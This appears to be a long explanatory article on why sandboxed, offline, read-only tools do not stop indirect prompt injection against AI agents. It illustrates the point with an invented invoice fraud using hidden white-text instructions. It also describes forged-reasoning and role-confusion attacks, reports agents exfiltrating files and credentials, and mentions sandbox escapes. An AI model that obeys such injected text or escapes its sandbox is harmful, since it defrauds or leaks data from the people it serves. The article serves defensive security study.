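# Sandboxed, offline and read-only tools as a security boundary for AI agents that read untrusted content

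## The claim that an offline, read-only tool is safe, and the terms needed to test it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop in which it calls tools, reads their results and decides what to do next. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a file reader, a database query, a web search or a shell, which runs typed commands. The model chooses which calls to make, often with nobody watching, so the people who deploy agents limit what the tools can do, usually with a sandbox. A sandbox is an enforced limit on which files, processes and network destinations a program can reach. An offline tool runs in a process that cannot open network connections, and a read-only tool cannot change the data or system it reads.

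Developers often assume that an offline, read-only tool raises no security question. Security engineers want to protect confidentiality, which means keeping data from people who should not have it, and integrity, which means keeping data and decisions from being altered by people who should not alter them. Developers reason that the tool cannot leak what it reads because it cannot reach the network, and cannot damage anything because it cannot write, so a security review would be wasted effort.

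The argument works only if something outside the tool enforces both restrictions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, lets a tool's author label it read-only. In a blog post, the project calls this label a hint and warns that a dishonest author can put it on a tool that deletes files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A guarantee that a tool cannot send data out has to come from network controls or a sandbox.

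The argument also requires the tool to be both offline and read-only. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Action Confirmation for Read only tool*, a developer asked why ChatGPT kept requesting confirmation for an app whose tools were all read-only. One respondent answered that read tools can still leak data to servers. For example, a web search changes nothing, but it sends the query to whoever runs the search engine.

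### Where developers rely on it

Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, needs the user's approval for shell commands and file edits but not for file reads and text searches, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. It also runs a built-in list of read-only shell commands, including `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, without a prompt. However, Anthropic notes elsewhere in the manual that the file-reading tools still prompt for paths outside the working directory. Model Context Protocol describes similar behavior for other software, where a program that trusts a tool's source may skip the confirmation dialog if the tool is labeled read-only.

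Skipping a confirmation is a smaller step than skipping a security review. Reviews of actual tools come closer to the full claim that an offline, read-only tool is safe. ClawHub distributes add-ons for an agent called OpenClaw, including several PDF text extractors. One of them, ClawHub's *Extract PDF Text* (2026), comes with its developer's promise that it never sends data out and never modifies the original PDFs. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found that the code does neither and passed it in May 2026 with zero findings. An automated scan rated another extractor, ClawHub's *Pdf Text Extract* (2026), benign with high confidence, noting that it makes no network calls and does not access secrets. Both reviews assessed the add-ons themselves. VirusTotal checked the files in *Extract PDF Text* for prompt injection, but it could not examine the PDFs that users would later open.

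*A Context-Aware LLM-Based Action Safety Evaluator for Automation Agents* (Lin and Milani Fard, 2025) describes software that vets an agent's planned actions before they run. The software runs the opening read-only actions for real on the user's machine, without a sandbox, and uses a language model to simulate the rest. Lin and Milani Fard assume that read-only operations are safe, but concede that this may fail in practice, because a read can expose passwords or keys, and a list of running processes can show an attacker which ones to terminate.

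*Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, gives a more careful version of the claim. It recommends letting a coding agent read freely inside its project because "what it reads can inject; only a sink can act". A sink is a point at which the agent's output has an effect, such as a payment, a sent message, a file another program runs or a decision a person takes. The recommendation accounts for the agent reading hostile text, but it depends on someone guarding the sinks. A reviewer who looks only at the reading tool will not see the sinks.

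### The agent loop

To see how text gets from a reading tool to a sink, it helps to follow one pass through an agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the steps in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The agent program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which produces either a final answer or a tool call, that is, the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with.
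3. If the model has produced a tool call, the agent program runs the tool and appends the output to the prompt.
4. It sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user in place of another call.

In one of Bolin's examples, the model requests the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The program runs the command and adds the file's text to the list of items that make up the next prompt. A model's context is all the text it has when it produces its next step, and tool output is whatever a tool returns to be added to that context. Each new prompt in the example begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the file's contents are still present ten steps later, unless the program has condensed the conversation to save space.

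By the time the model reads the output of a command like `cat`, the command has finished and its sandbox has nothing left to restrain. Text that an offline tool extracts can also leave the machine. Codex obtains each step of the model's work through a web request, so when the model runs on a remote server, the very next request sends the text there. This transfer is part of the design and usually goes to a company the user has chosen to trust.

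### An invoice reader

In this invented example, a company receives its suppliers' invoices as PDF files and runs a text extractor on them in a container, a closed-off environment with its own file system and processes. The container has no network connection, and the invoice folder is mounted read-only, so the extractor can open files but not add, alter or delete them. The extractor returns the text of one invoice at a time to an agent. The agent's context already holds the accounts department's instructions and the supplier's record, which includes the open order, the agreed price and the bank account on file. The agent recommends paying the invoice or holding it, and a clerk acts on the recommendation.

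Harrow Paper, a supplier, bills the company $1,840 for an order it placed, payable to the account on file. The extractor returns the invoice's text. The model checks that the order, price and account match, then recommends paying, and the clerk pays.

A month later someone breaks into Harrow's mailbox and sends the next invoice, with the usual layout and a genuine order number but a different bank account. The thief has added two sentences at the foot of the page, in white type on a white background. They say that the accounts department has already confirmed the new bank details by telephone, and that anyone reviewing the invoice should treat the matter as settled and recommend payment. The clerk would see only blank space there, but the extractor returns the two sentences with everything else because they are text in the file. The model recommends paying, and the money goes to the thief.

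The extractor worked correctly both times. It opened no connection and changed no file, and a reviewer who checked its code, container and logs would find nothing to report. The thief altered a decision without compromising the confidentiality of the invoices or the integrity of the folder.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) analyzes such attacks with source-sink analysis, an older method from security engineering. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the source is the PDF and the sink is the clerk's decision to pay. The hidden sentences are an indirect prompt injection, which is text within content the agent reads that redirects the agent from the user's task.

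Both invoices are untrusted content, meaning text, images or files that someone outside the deployment could have written or altered. The honest invoice counts because the label depends on who could have written the file, and the company cannot tell in advance which of its suppliers' mailboxes a thief controls.

A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust, and where that data should be checked. In the example, the invoice crosses one when its text enters the model's context alongside the accounts department's instructions. The model's recommendation crosses another when it reaches the clerk, and nobody checks anything at either point.

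### The tool, its output and the agent

The claim that the invoice reader is safe could refer to the extractor's process, the text it returns, or the agent that reads that text. "Offline" and "read-only" describe what the process can do to the files and networks around it, and they stop applying when the process exits.

Knowing that a tool is sandboxed, offline or read-only gives no information about the text it returns. A paragraph written by an attacker passes through a sandbox unchanged. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has separate labels for whether a tool modifies anything and whether it deals with outside entities. The MCP post explains that the second label, `openWorldHint`, concerns what a tool's output might carry back, so it matters as much after the call as before. Even so, the author of an invoice reader might in good faith mark it as closed to the outside world because it reads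 only a local folder, although strangers wrote every file in that folder. The post acknowledges that "external" depends on where a tool runs, and it advises treating anything external as a possible source of untrusted content.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from May 2026, draws the same distinction from experience. It counts tool output as an attack surface even when the tool itself is trustworthy. For example, a connector to GitHub, the code-hosting site, can pass every malware check and still load an attacker's doctored README into the model's context. The ClawHub review of *PDF Text Extractor* (2026) gives a similar caution. It rates the tool benign but adds that extracted text should not be treated as instructions. That advice is for whoever operates the agent, since the extractor cannot control how a model treats its output.

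Sandboxing one tool does not change the agent's own permissions. The sandbox that Codex describes to its model covers only the built-in shell tool, and Bolin writes that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic says that Claude Code's sandbox likewise applies to shell commands and the processes they start, while separate permission rules govern the other tools. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, the whole agent loop originally ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic later moved the loop outside and left only code execution inside, because a virtual machine failure had made the product unusable. Its engineers judged the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still confines the code. That judgment is fair for the code, but the part of the system that reads the results and decides what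 to do next now runs outside the virtual machine.

So two deployments can use the same extractor and carry quite different risks. If the agent can only display a recommendation, a hostile invoice can do harm only if the clerk acts on it. If the agent can also send e-mail or change supplier records, the same invoice could cause it to do those things too. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a tool that searches e-mail, which can't be judged safe or dangerous without knowing what other tools are in the session.

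### What the claim gets right

The restrictions are still worth having. Anthropic states that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more broadly than one that writes to production, the live system a business depends on. Its engineers consider the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do if an attacker fully misled it. An agent that cannot write to the database cannot wipe its records, whatever text it has read. But because this comparison is between agents, it supports the safety claim where the read-only limit covers everything the agent can do to the database, and supports it less strongly where one read-only tool sits beside others that can write.

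Letting harmless reads through without asking can also improve security. Claude Code at first asked users to approve each risky step, and they approved about 93% of the requests, paying less attention the more they saw. A sandbox that let the agent work without interruption inside fixed limits cut prompts by 84%. A clerk or developer who doesn't have to approve every file read by an offline text extractor has more attention left for payments and deletions, where scrutiny does more good.

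The invoice reader's container keeps the extractor from sending the company's files to a stranger or deleting them, even if a malformed PDF takes control of the program, but it did not stop the payment to the wrong account. Which risks does an offline, read-only tool remove from a deployment, and which does it leave for someone else to handle?

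## What a sandbox, no network and read-only access guarantee

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can reject the request, and it enforces most of the restrictions on the invoice reader's extractor this way. These restrictions hold even if an attacker takes over the extractor, because the extractor's own code does not enforce them.

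### How each restriction works

On macOS, a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt checks what a process does against a profile, a list of rules about the files, network destinations and system services the process may use. On Linux, a program called bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the file system, and the process can't open folders missing from that view. Linux also has seccomp, a filter that the kernel runs on every system call a process makes. On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap for most of its file restrictions and seccomp to block the calls that open connections. Seccomp can't identify which file a call refers to, so it suits blanket bans better than rules about particular folders.

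Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic set it to allow reads, to allow writes only inside the project folder, and to deny network access by default. A process in this sandbox can therefore read files unrelated to the project, so confidentiality depends mainly on blocking network access.

A sandbox of this kind blocks only what its rules forbid. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports the security company Pillar's findings on four coding agents. One of them, Google's Antigravity, ran under a Seatbelt profile that allowed everything except a list of forbidden operations. The researchers found that the list omitted operating-system features that let code run outside the sandbox. Google accepted the report as valid but judged the flaw difficult to exploit. A profile that forbids everything except a list of permitted operations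 is safer, because a forgotten entry usually breaks a feature instead of opening a security hole.

A container combines separate views of files, processes and the network with limits on memory and processor time. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can bypass every control at once, as Docker's *What is Sandbox Security?* warns. gVisor places a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the real one. This second kernel handles the container's system calls, which leaves hostile code fewer ways to reach the host. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel and runs under a hypervisor, a program that divides the physical hardware among virtual machines. In its documentation, Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines "excellent" when set up correctly, though both reduce speed, and says that the strength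 of an ordinary container depends on its configuration.

Some ways of blocking egress (traffic from the sandbox to the network) are much stronger than others. The surest is to give the sandbox no network interface. A kernel filter that drops outgoing traffic is also hard to evade. A much weaker method is to set an environment variable that names a proxy (a relay for web traffic). Ordinary programs follow this setting, but hostile code can ignore it and connect directly.

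A process with no network access may still be able to reach other services on the same machine. Cohen and colleagues found that restricted agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could send commands to Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox with wider permissions. Programs usually contact that service through a special file called a socket, so removing network access does not stop an agent that can reach the socket. The vendors have since fixed the problem.

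With a read-only mount, the kernel rejects every attempt to write, rename or delete a file in the mounted folder. A program with administrator rights inside the container cannot get around this unless it also has permission to change the mount. Claude Cowork offers read-only access, full write access, and a middle setting that allows writing but not deletion. Anthropic warns about symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. If the software checks a path before following its links, a link inside a permitted folder can lead to a file outside it. A read-only mount does not limit reading, so an extractor with the whole invoice folder mounted can read every supplier's invoices.

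Databases have their own permission system. An administrator can create a role (an account with a set of permissions) that can read certain tables but not change them. The database checks those permissions on every statement.

The table shows how these restrictions apply to four threats: a hostile file that takes over the parser, deletion of the company's files, a direct leak from the tool to an outsider, and output that misleads whoever receives it.

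| Restriction | Exploited parser | Deleted files | Direct leak | Misleading output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox (Seatbelt, bubblewrap, seccomp) | Confines it to permitted files and calls, unless the kernel has a flaw | Limits deletion to writable folders | Stops it if the rules deny network access | |
| gVisor container | Confines it, with less of the host kernel exposed | Limits deletion to writable mounts | Stops it only if the network is also off | |
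| Virtual machine | Confines it behind a separate kernel | Limits deletion to writable mounts | Stops it only if the network is also off | |
| Blocked egress | Keeps it from contacting the attacker or internal servers | No effect | Stops it | |
| Read-only mount | Keeps it from altering the mounted files | Stops it for the mounted files | No effect | |
| Restricted database role | Limits what it can do with a stolen database login | Protects records, not files | Limits which records it can read | |

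The last column is empty because each restriction only limits what a process can reach. None checks whether the text the process returns is true or safe to act on, and an extractor has to return text to be useful.

The other columns matter because they do not depend on the model's judgment. In February 2026, during an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the employee had supplied the prompt, the software that screens for attacks had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defenses in such a case are egress controls that block the transfer and file access limits that keep the credentials out of reach.

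### A hostile file that attacks the parser

The thief in the invoice example used text to target the model. A more skilled attacker could target the extractor instead, and isolation is most useful against that kind of attack. The extractor has to parse whatever bytes a stranger sends, and a PDF can contain fonts, images, forms and scripts, each of which needs its own code, and that code may have bugs.

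Apache Tika is an open-source library that extracts text from PDFs and many other formats. SecurityWeek reports that search engines, content management systems and data analysis tools depend on it. In August 2025, *CVE-2025-54988* (Allison, 2025) disclosed a critical flaw in Tika that two people at Amazon had reported. The flaw concerned XFA, which stores a form inside a PDF as XML, a text format built from nested tags.

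XML lets a document define an entity, a short name that the parser replaces with longer content. An external entity takes its content from outside the document, such as from a file on the same computer or a web address. To exploit Tika, an attacker would create a PDF containing a form with an external entity that pointed to a private file or an internal server. A vulnerable copy of Tika would open the file or send the request while extracting the text, even if nobody clicked on anything in the PDF. Allison warned that an attacker might use this to read sensitive data or trigger requests to internal systems and third-party servers.

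In December a second advisory, *CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, 2025), widened the list of affected software. Attacks entered through the PDF module, but the faulty code was in Tika's core library, in versions 1.13 to 3.2.1. Anyone who had followed the August advisory and updated the PDF module, but had not updated the core to version 3.2.2, was still vulnerable and could have remained so for more than three months without knowing it. SecurityWeek gives the second listing a severity of 10 out of 10, against 8.4 for the first.

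A container with no network would have protected that company from part of the attack throughout those months. Tika would still have tried to send the attacker's requests, but they could not have reached an internal server or the attacker's machine. Tika could still have opened local files, but only those inside the container, which in the invoice example are the invoices and the extractor's own files. The company could limit this further by mounting one invoice at a time.

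Other parser flaws let an attacker run their own code. Apache Tika's *Security Model* advises users to assume that a hostile file may crash, hang or take over the parsing process. It says that Tika is not a security boundary, because Tika uses many outside libraries that may contain undiscovered flaws. It recommends running Tika in a sandbox with only the network access and permissions it needs.

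Suppose a malicious invoice takes over the extractor in this way. The attacker's code cannot send the invoices anywhere or delete them, but it controls the text that the extractor returns. If the same process then reads Harrow Paper's next genuine invoice, the code could replace the bank account in that text too. Starting a fresh container for each invoice would prevent this, because the attacker's code would disappear with the old container.

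A hostile file can also do damage by using up memory, processor time or disk space, even if the tool reading it is offline and read-only. Apache Tika calls process isolation the primary defense, since a file that crashes a separate parsing process leaves the main application running. Isolating the process this way does not by itself block access to the network or to private files. Tika limits the process's memory and time but not its disk use, so a document may still fill the temporary folder.

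### Enforced and declared properties

Code in a container with no network interface cannot open a connection to another machine, regardless of what its author promised. Many tools, though, are only labeled offline or read-only, with nothing to enforce the label.

The MCP labels are the most widely shared example. In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the agent program that connects to it. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four of these labels, called hints, to each tool.

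| Hint | Question it answers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | False |
| `destructiveHint` | If it makes changes, can they destroy something? | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | False |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside entities? | True |

If a tool's author sets none of the hints, the client should assume by default that the tool can make destructive changes, is unsafe to call twice and exchanges data with the outside world. Model Context Protocol acknowledges that many servers ship without hints and that clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

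During the original review of the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use one that it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore every hint from an untrusted server. The final specification tells clients to treat hints as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's Java documentation, *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, is stricter and says that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server.

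A client may skip the confirmation for a tool marked read-only, so a malicious server has an incentive to set `readOnlyHint` to true. The user then never sees the request that would have revealed the attack. The hint is therefore useful only when the client already has grounds to trust the server, and most clients treat its installation as sufficient grounds. Anthropic points out that installation is a weaker reason to trust a remote tool than a local one. A user can inspect a local program and keep a fixed version of it, whereas the operator of a remote tool can change what it does after the user has approved it.

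A company that runs its own MCP servers can still use the hints to decide which calls need confirmation, or combine them with other information in an automatic policy. Developers have proposed more labels, including some for untrusted output. But a client still needs enforced controls for safety. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that much recent research similarly tries to build boundaries into the system's structure instead of relying on instructions in a prompt.

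#### Commands that look read-only

A coding agent often decides whether a shell command is safe by looking it up in a list. Codex CLI's list included `git show`, which normally displays a saved change to a project. Cohen and colleagues found that Codex approved the command by name without accounting for its arguments, so an attacker could use the approved command to run code. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug.

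Some Git options change what a command does. For example, `--output` makes `git show` write its result to a file, and other options and settings can make Git run a separate program. To judge a command, the agent program has to consider the exact arguments, the folder where the command will run and the configuration files Git will load there, because a list of safe command names, however long, can't account for these.

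A read-only mount avoids the problem because it does not depend on recognizing the command. If `git show` tries to write to a file in the mounted folder, the kernel rejects the attempt, as it would for any other program. The list of safe commands is then needed only for deciding when to interrupt the user, which is easier.

#### Read-only database modes

A database tool can have a similar weakness. Suppose the accounts department gives its agent a tool that runs each query to a PostgreSQL database in a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as a unit, and in a read-only one PostgreSQL rejects statements that change the stored tables. But if the tool accepts several statements at once, the first can end the transaction and the second can delete a table. The second statement runs with all the permissions of the tool's database account.

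It is safer to have the tool log in under a role that can only read than to filter out such queries, because the tool's author would have to anticipate every way of writing them. The database will then reject the deletion whether or not a read-only transaction is open. A role can also limit which tables the tool reads, which a read-only transaction cannot do. The administrator still has to check the database's stored functions, because some run with their owner's permissions, and a query that appears only to read could call one that writes.

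### How well sandboxes have held up

Anthropic reports that hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor have all been dependable across its products, but a proxy its own engineers wrote to filter network traffic let data out through a permitted destination. Anthropic's own code in Claude Code had a different weakness, which was that it read a project's settings, which can contain commands, before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic concludes that the weakest layer is the one a company builds itself. Developers had been hardening gVisor and seccomp against well-resourced attackers long before AI agents existed, so Anthropic's engineers focused their review on the newer code around them.

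This is one company's account of its own products, but Pillar's research points the same way. In almost every case that Cohen and colleagues describe, the damage came through something outside the sandbox that trusted what the agent had written, without the agent breaking the sandbox directly. The standard components also have flaws. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, calls the protection weak and says that agents have escaped sandboxes both on instruction and on their own initiative. He cites the recent Copy.Fail flaw as a reminder that isolation relying on a shared kernel has limits, and so prefers remote environments. He also notes that many agents ship with the sandbox turned off, so a company may be relying on a feature that nobody has enabled.

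In 2026 agents at AI laboratories reached real systems from test environments, in some cases through misconfiguration.

Isolation can also make an attack harder to notice. Companies often install software that monitors each computer for suspicious activity, but it could not detect activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterward, though it acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring.

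### A scale for comparing sandboxes

People use the word "sandbox" for anything from a read-only folder to a virtual machine. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (March 2026) compares them by scoring each product on seven separate layers: isolation of the running code, resource limits, file access, network access, handling of passwords and keys, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength from 0 to 4, which the scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines as follows.

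| Score | Level | Meaning | Example for network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing restricts the process | Full network access |
| 1 | Cooperative | The process can ignore or bypass the limit | A proxy setting that programs may ignore |
| 2 | Software-enforced | The process cannot bypass the limit, but the operator can change it | A proxy that all traffic has to pass through |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The kernel applies the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session | A kernel filter on addresses |
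| 4 | Structural | The thing to protect, or the means of attack, is absent from the sandbox | No network interface |

A high score on one layer does not make up for a low score on another. E2B, a cloud service that runs agents' code in small virtual machines, scores 4 for isolating the code but only 1 for handling passwords and keys, because the agent can read them. georgebuilds says that the most common arrangement is a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed keys, and that it gives a false sense of security. The suggested remedy is to combine products so that one covers the gaps in another.

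The guide says that a limit which depends on the sandbox's isolation cannot be stronger than that isolation. An ordinary container scores 2, or 3 with a filter such as seccomp, so the invoice reader's network limit should get the same score, even though its container's lack of a network interface would otherwise seem to earn a 4. An attacker who broke out of the container could reach the host's network. Running the extractor in a virtual machine with no network interface would raise both scores to 4.

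The published scores call for some caution. georgebuilds gives Claude Code a 3 for isolation, although the guide allows at most 1 if a sandbox has an escape hatch. According to Anthropic, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox. The 3 therefore seems to apply to the sandbox when it is on, not to the product as people use it.

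TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, says that nearly all the scores come from reading documentation, not from testing. The guide itself calls such scores preliminary. The article also criticizes the taxonomy for not covering what happens after a sandbox fails, such as how quickly someone notices or can shut the agent down. It tried to score the environment from which OpenAI's models had escaped, but the public accounts gave too little detail about most of the layers.

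The taxonomy's seven threats include data theft, destruction and escape from the sandbox, but not false or manipulative answers. It covers only what an agent can do after making a bad decision, not why the agent makes one. A company could therefore get a 4 on every layer of its extractor's sandbox and still pay the thief because the extractor returned a false answer.

### The agent outside the container

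An offline extractor can serve an agent whose loop and model calls run outside the container with full network access. Data that cannot leave the container directly can then leak through the agent. Suppose a hostile invoice used a flaw like Tika's to copy another supplier's invoice into the extracted text. The extractor would return that text to the agent program, which would send it to the company that runs the model. If the agent could also send e-mail, an instruction hidden in the same PDF might cause it to forward the text to the attacker. As McKerchar points out, a sandbox does not protect against misuse of the tools and credentials that an agent needs for its work.

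## How text returned by a safe tool changes what an agent does

Most programs keep their instructions separate from the data they handle. The invoice extractor copies the words on a page without acting on them, even if they are instructions. A language model doesn't separate the two. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, traces the problem to the agent's context. Markers show where the developer's instructions, the user's request and each tool's output begin, but the model processes all of it as one sequence of text.

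A model can mistake data for instructions. Greshake and colleagues described the attack that exploits this weakness, indirect prompt injection, in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) credits them with identifying the weakness.

### How a model infers who is speaking

The markers divide the context into roles, such as the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, the model's own reasoning, and tool output. Developers train models to give system text the most authority and user text the second most, and to use tool output as information without obeying it.

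A supplier who writes an invoice doesn't control the marker around it, which the agent program adds. But nothing enforces the marker the way the kernel enforces a read-only mount. A model follows the marker only because of its training, and other features of the text can override that training.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured which features of a text affect the role a model assigns to it. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the markers for each of five roles in turn. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the assigned role from the model's internal activity. The passages were the same for every role, so the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

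The researchers first applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI released for anyone to run. The conversation included some of the model's private reasoning. With the correct markers, the probe gave that reasoning text an average 85% probability of being reasoning. Without any markers, the figure was 83%. When the researchers marked the whole conversation as user text, the figure was 85% again, and the probability of user text was only 2%. The model was identifying its reasoning by style rather than by marker.

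The text used to attack an agent usually sounds like a user but arrives as tool output. Ye and colleagues reproduced this by placing messages from 200 real conversations inside tool markers. Across four models, a probe still gave the messages a 76–88% probability of being user text, and at most a 20% probability of being tool output.

These readings also predicted whether attacks would work. The researchers wrote 212 templates around one command to upload a secret file. Some templates imitated the chat format of another model, and some stated that the text came from the user. The researchers hid the templates in webpages that an agent had to summarize, and ran 1,000 attempts. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% when it rated the command most like user text. Templates stating that the text came from the user made up 24% of the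 total, but all of the 5% that the probe rated most like user text.

Another version of the attack imitates the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues tried it on OpenAI models from 2025, including o4-mini and GPT-5. In one test, an agent with a shell and a file of secrets had to summarize a webpage. A fake user command on the page worked in 0–2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked in 26%. Adding forged reasoning that justified the command raised the success rate to 56–70%.

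In a related test with harmful chat requests, forged reasoning worked about as well when it was absurd, such as permitting a request because the user was wearing a green shirt. Rewording the reasoning to keep its argument but remove the model's usual style cut success from 61% to 10%. The later a passage came in the context, the lower the probe scored it as system text, and adding system markers made no difference.

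The probes covered four models of moderate size, so larger models may identify roles differently. But the attacks worked on several models without the probes, and they show that wording alone can lead a model to give tool output the authority of a user.

### The confused deputy

An attacker whose text persuades the model can use the agent's permissions without having any of their own. Security engineers call a program tricked this way a confused deputy. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write in a system folder so that it could record usage statistics. The same folder held the billing records. A user with no access to the folder asked the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write that file and nothing checked whose request it was carrying out, so it overwrote the billing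 records.

The agent that reads invoices is in a similar position. The clerk has no reason to trust the thief but does trust the agent's recommendation, and the hidden sentences make the agent recommend what the thief wants.

Anthropic describes a real case in Claude Cowork in which Claude followed instructions hidden in a file in the user's working folder. It read the user's other files and uploaded them to an attacker's account. The attacker could not open those files directly, but Claude could because the user had given it access to the folder.

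Ordinary permission checks do not stop such an attack, because the agent has permission for everything it does. Anthropic notes that the log contains only a successful, authorized request. Tightening the extractor's sandbox doesn't help either, because the attacker uses the agent's permissions, not the extractor's.

### Open commands, disguised requests and false data

An open command is text plainly worded as an instruction to the agent, such as a line on an invoice telling it to ignore its instructions and recommend payment. According to OpenAI, early attacks could be as simple as adding a command to a Wikipedia article, and models often obeyed. Later models mostly ignore such commands. When Rahman and Kim tried ten kinds of openly worded attack on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, all 200 attempts failed.

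A disguised request looks like a normal step in the work. OpenAI describes an e-mail that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It read like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring, with a list of routine tasks and a statement that the assistant had full authorization to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's e-mails about new employees. OpenAI says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating someone with a plausible story.

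Rahman and Kim measured how much disguising a secret can affect whether an agent leaks it. They gave an agent a made-up secret token, told it to send the token only to one trusted server, and asked it to summarize a webpage. An attack counted only if the agent protected the token when reading a clean page and leaked it when reading the hostile one. When the hostile page described the token as a checksum to attach to the summary, GPT-4o leaked it in all 20 attempts. It did the same when the page described the token as a configuration value. Across eight versions of the attack, the success rate was 40%.

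In a second run, the researchers removed the instruction to keep the token secret, and the rate rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%. They concluded that the model had read the request as part of the task rather than overcoming a rule. A page that used the same wording but called the token a credential did not obtain it in any of 20 attempts. The model seems to have reacted more to alarming words on the page than to its own instructions.

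Whether a sentence is an attack can also depend on what the user wanted. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, imagine a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. An agent asked to summarize the document should report that sentence without acting on it, but the sentence is a legitimate instruction if the user asked the agent to do what the document says. A filter therefore needs information about the task, and sometimes about who sent the document.

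False data can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. Suppose the thief had omitted the advice to recommend payment from the forged Harrow Paper invoice and kept only the statement that the accounts department had confirmed the new account by telephone. The agent might still have recommended paying, because a confirmed change of account is a good reason to use the new one.

A filter that looks for instructions will find none in that statement. A more sophisticated filter that read only the text would also fail, because Harrow Paper could send the same words after a real phone call. The filter would have to treat both invoices alike, so it would either pass the fraud or block the honest supplier. The company needs another source, such as the employee who supposedly made the call, to find out whether it took place. OpenAI similarly says that detecting a well-developed attack becomes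 as difficult as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

Monitoring the agent for unusual actions may not reveal the fraud either. Chang and colleagues distinguish attacks that change which tools an agent uses from attacks that change only the content of its calls or answers. A misled invoice agent uses its usual tool and returns a recommendation in the usual format, so the clerk has no obvious reason to doubt it.

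### How often attacks succeed

Attack success rates depend on the model, the task and how hard the attacker tries. In March, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reported on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once. The full paper, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so those companies' own researchers contributed to this assessment of their models.

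Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker. In autumn 2026, its figures for an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark, while an attacker who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded about 5–6% of the time. Its July 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 5 lists attack success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The tests used different benchmarks, so the figures do not show that Opus 5 is weaker against a single attack.

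Tests with a fixed set of attacks can make a defense look stronger than it is. In *The attacker moves second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defense. According to Munirathinam's *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), their success rates were above 90% against twelve published defenses. Zhan and colleagues had earlier tested adaptive attacks on eight defenses and succeeded more than half the time against each.

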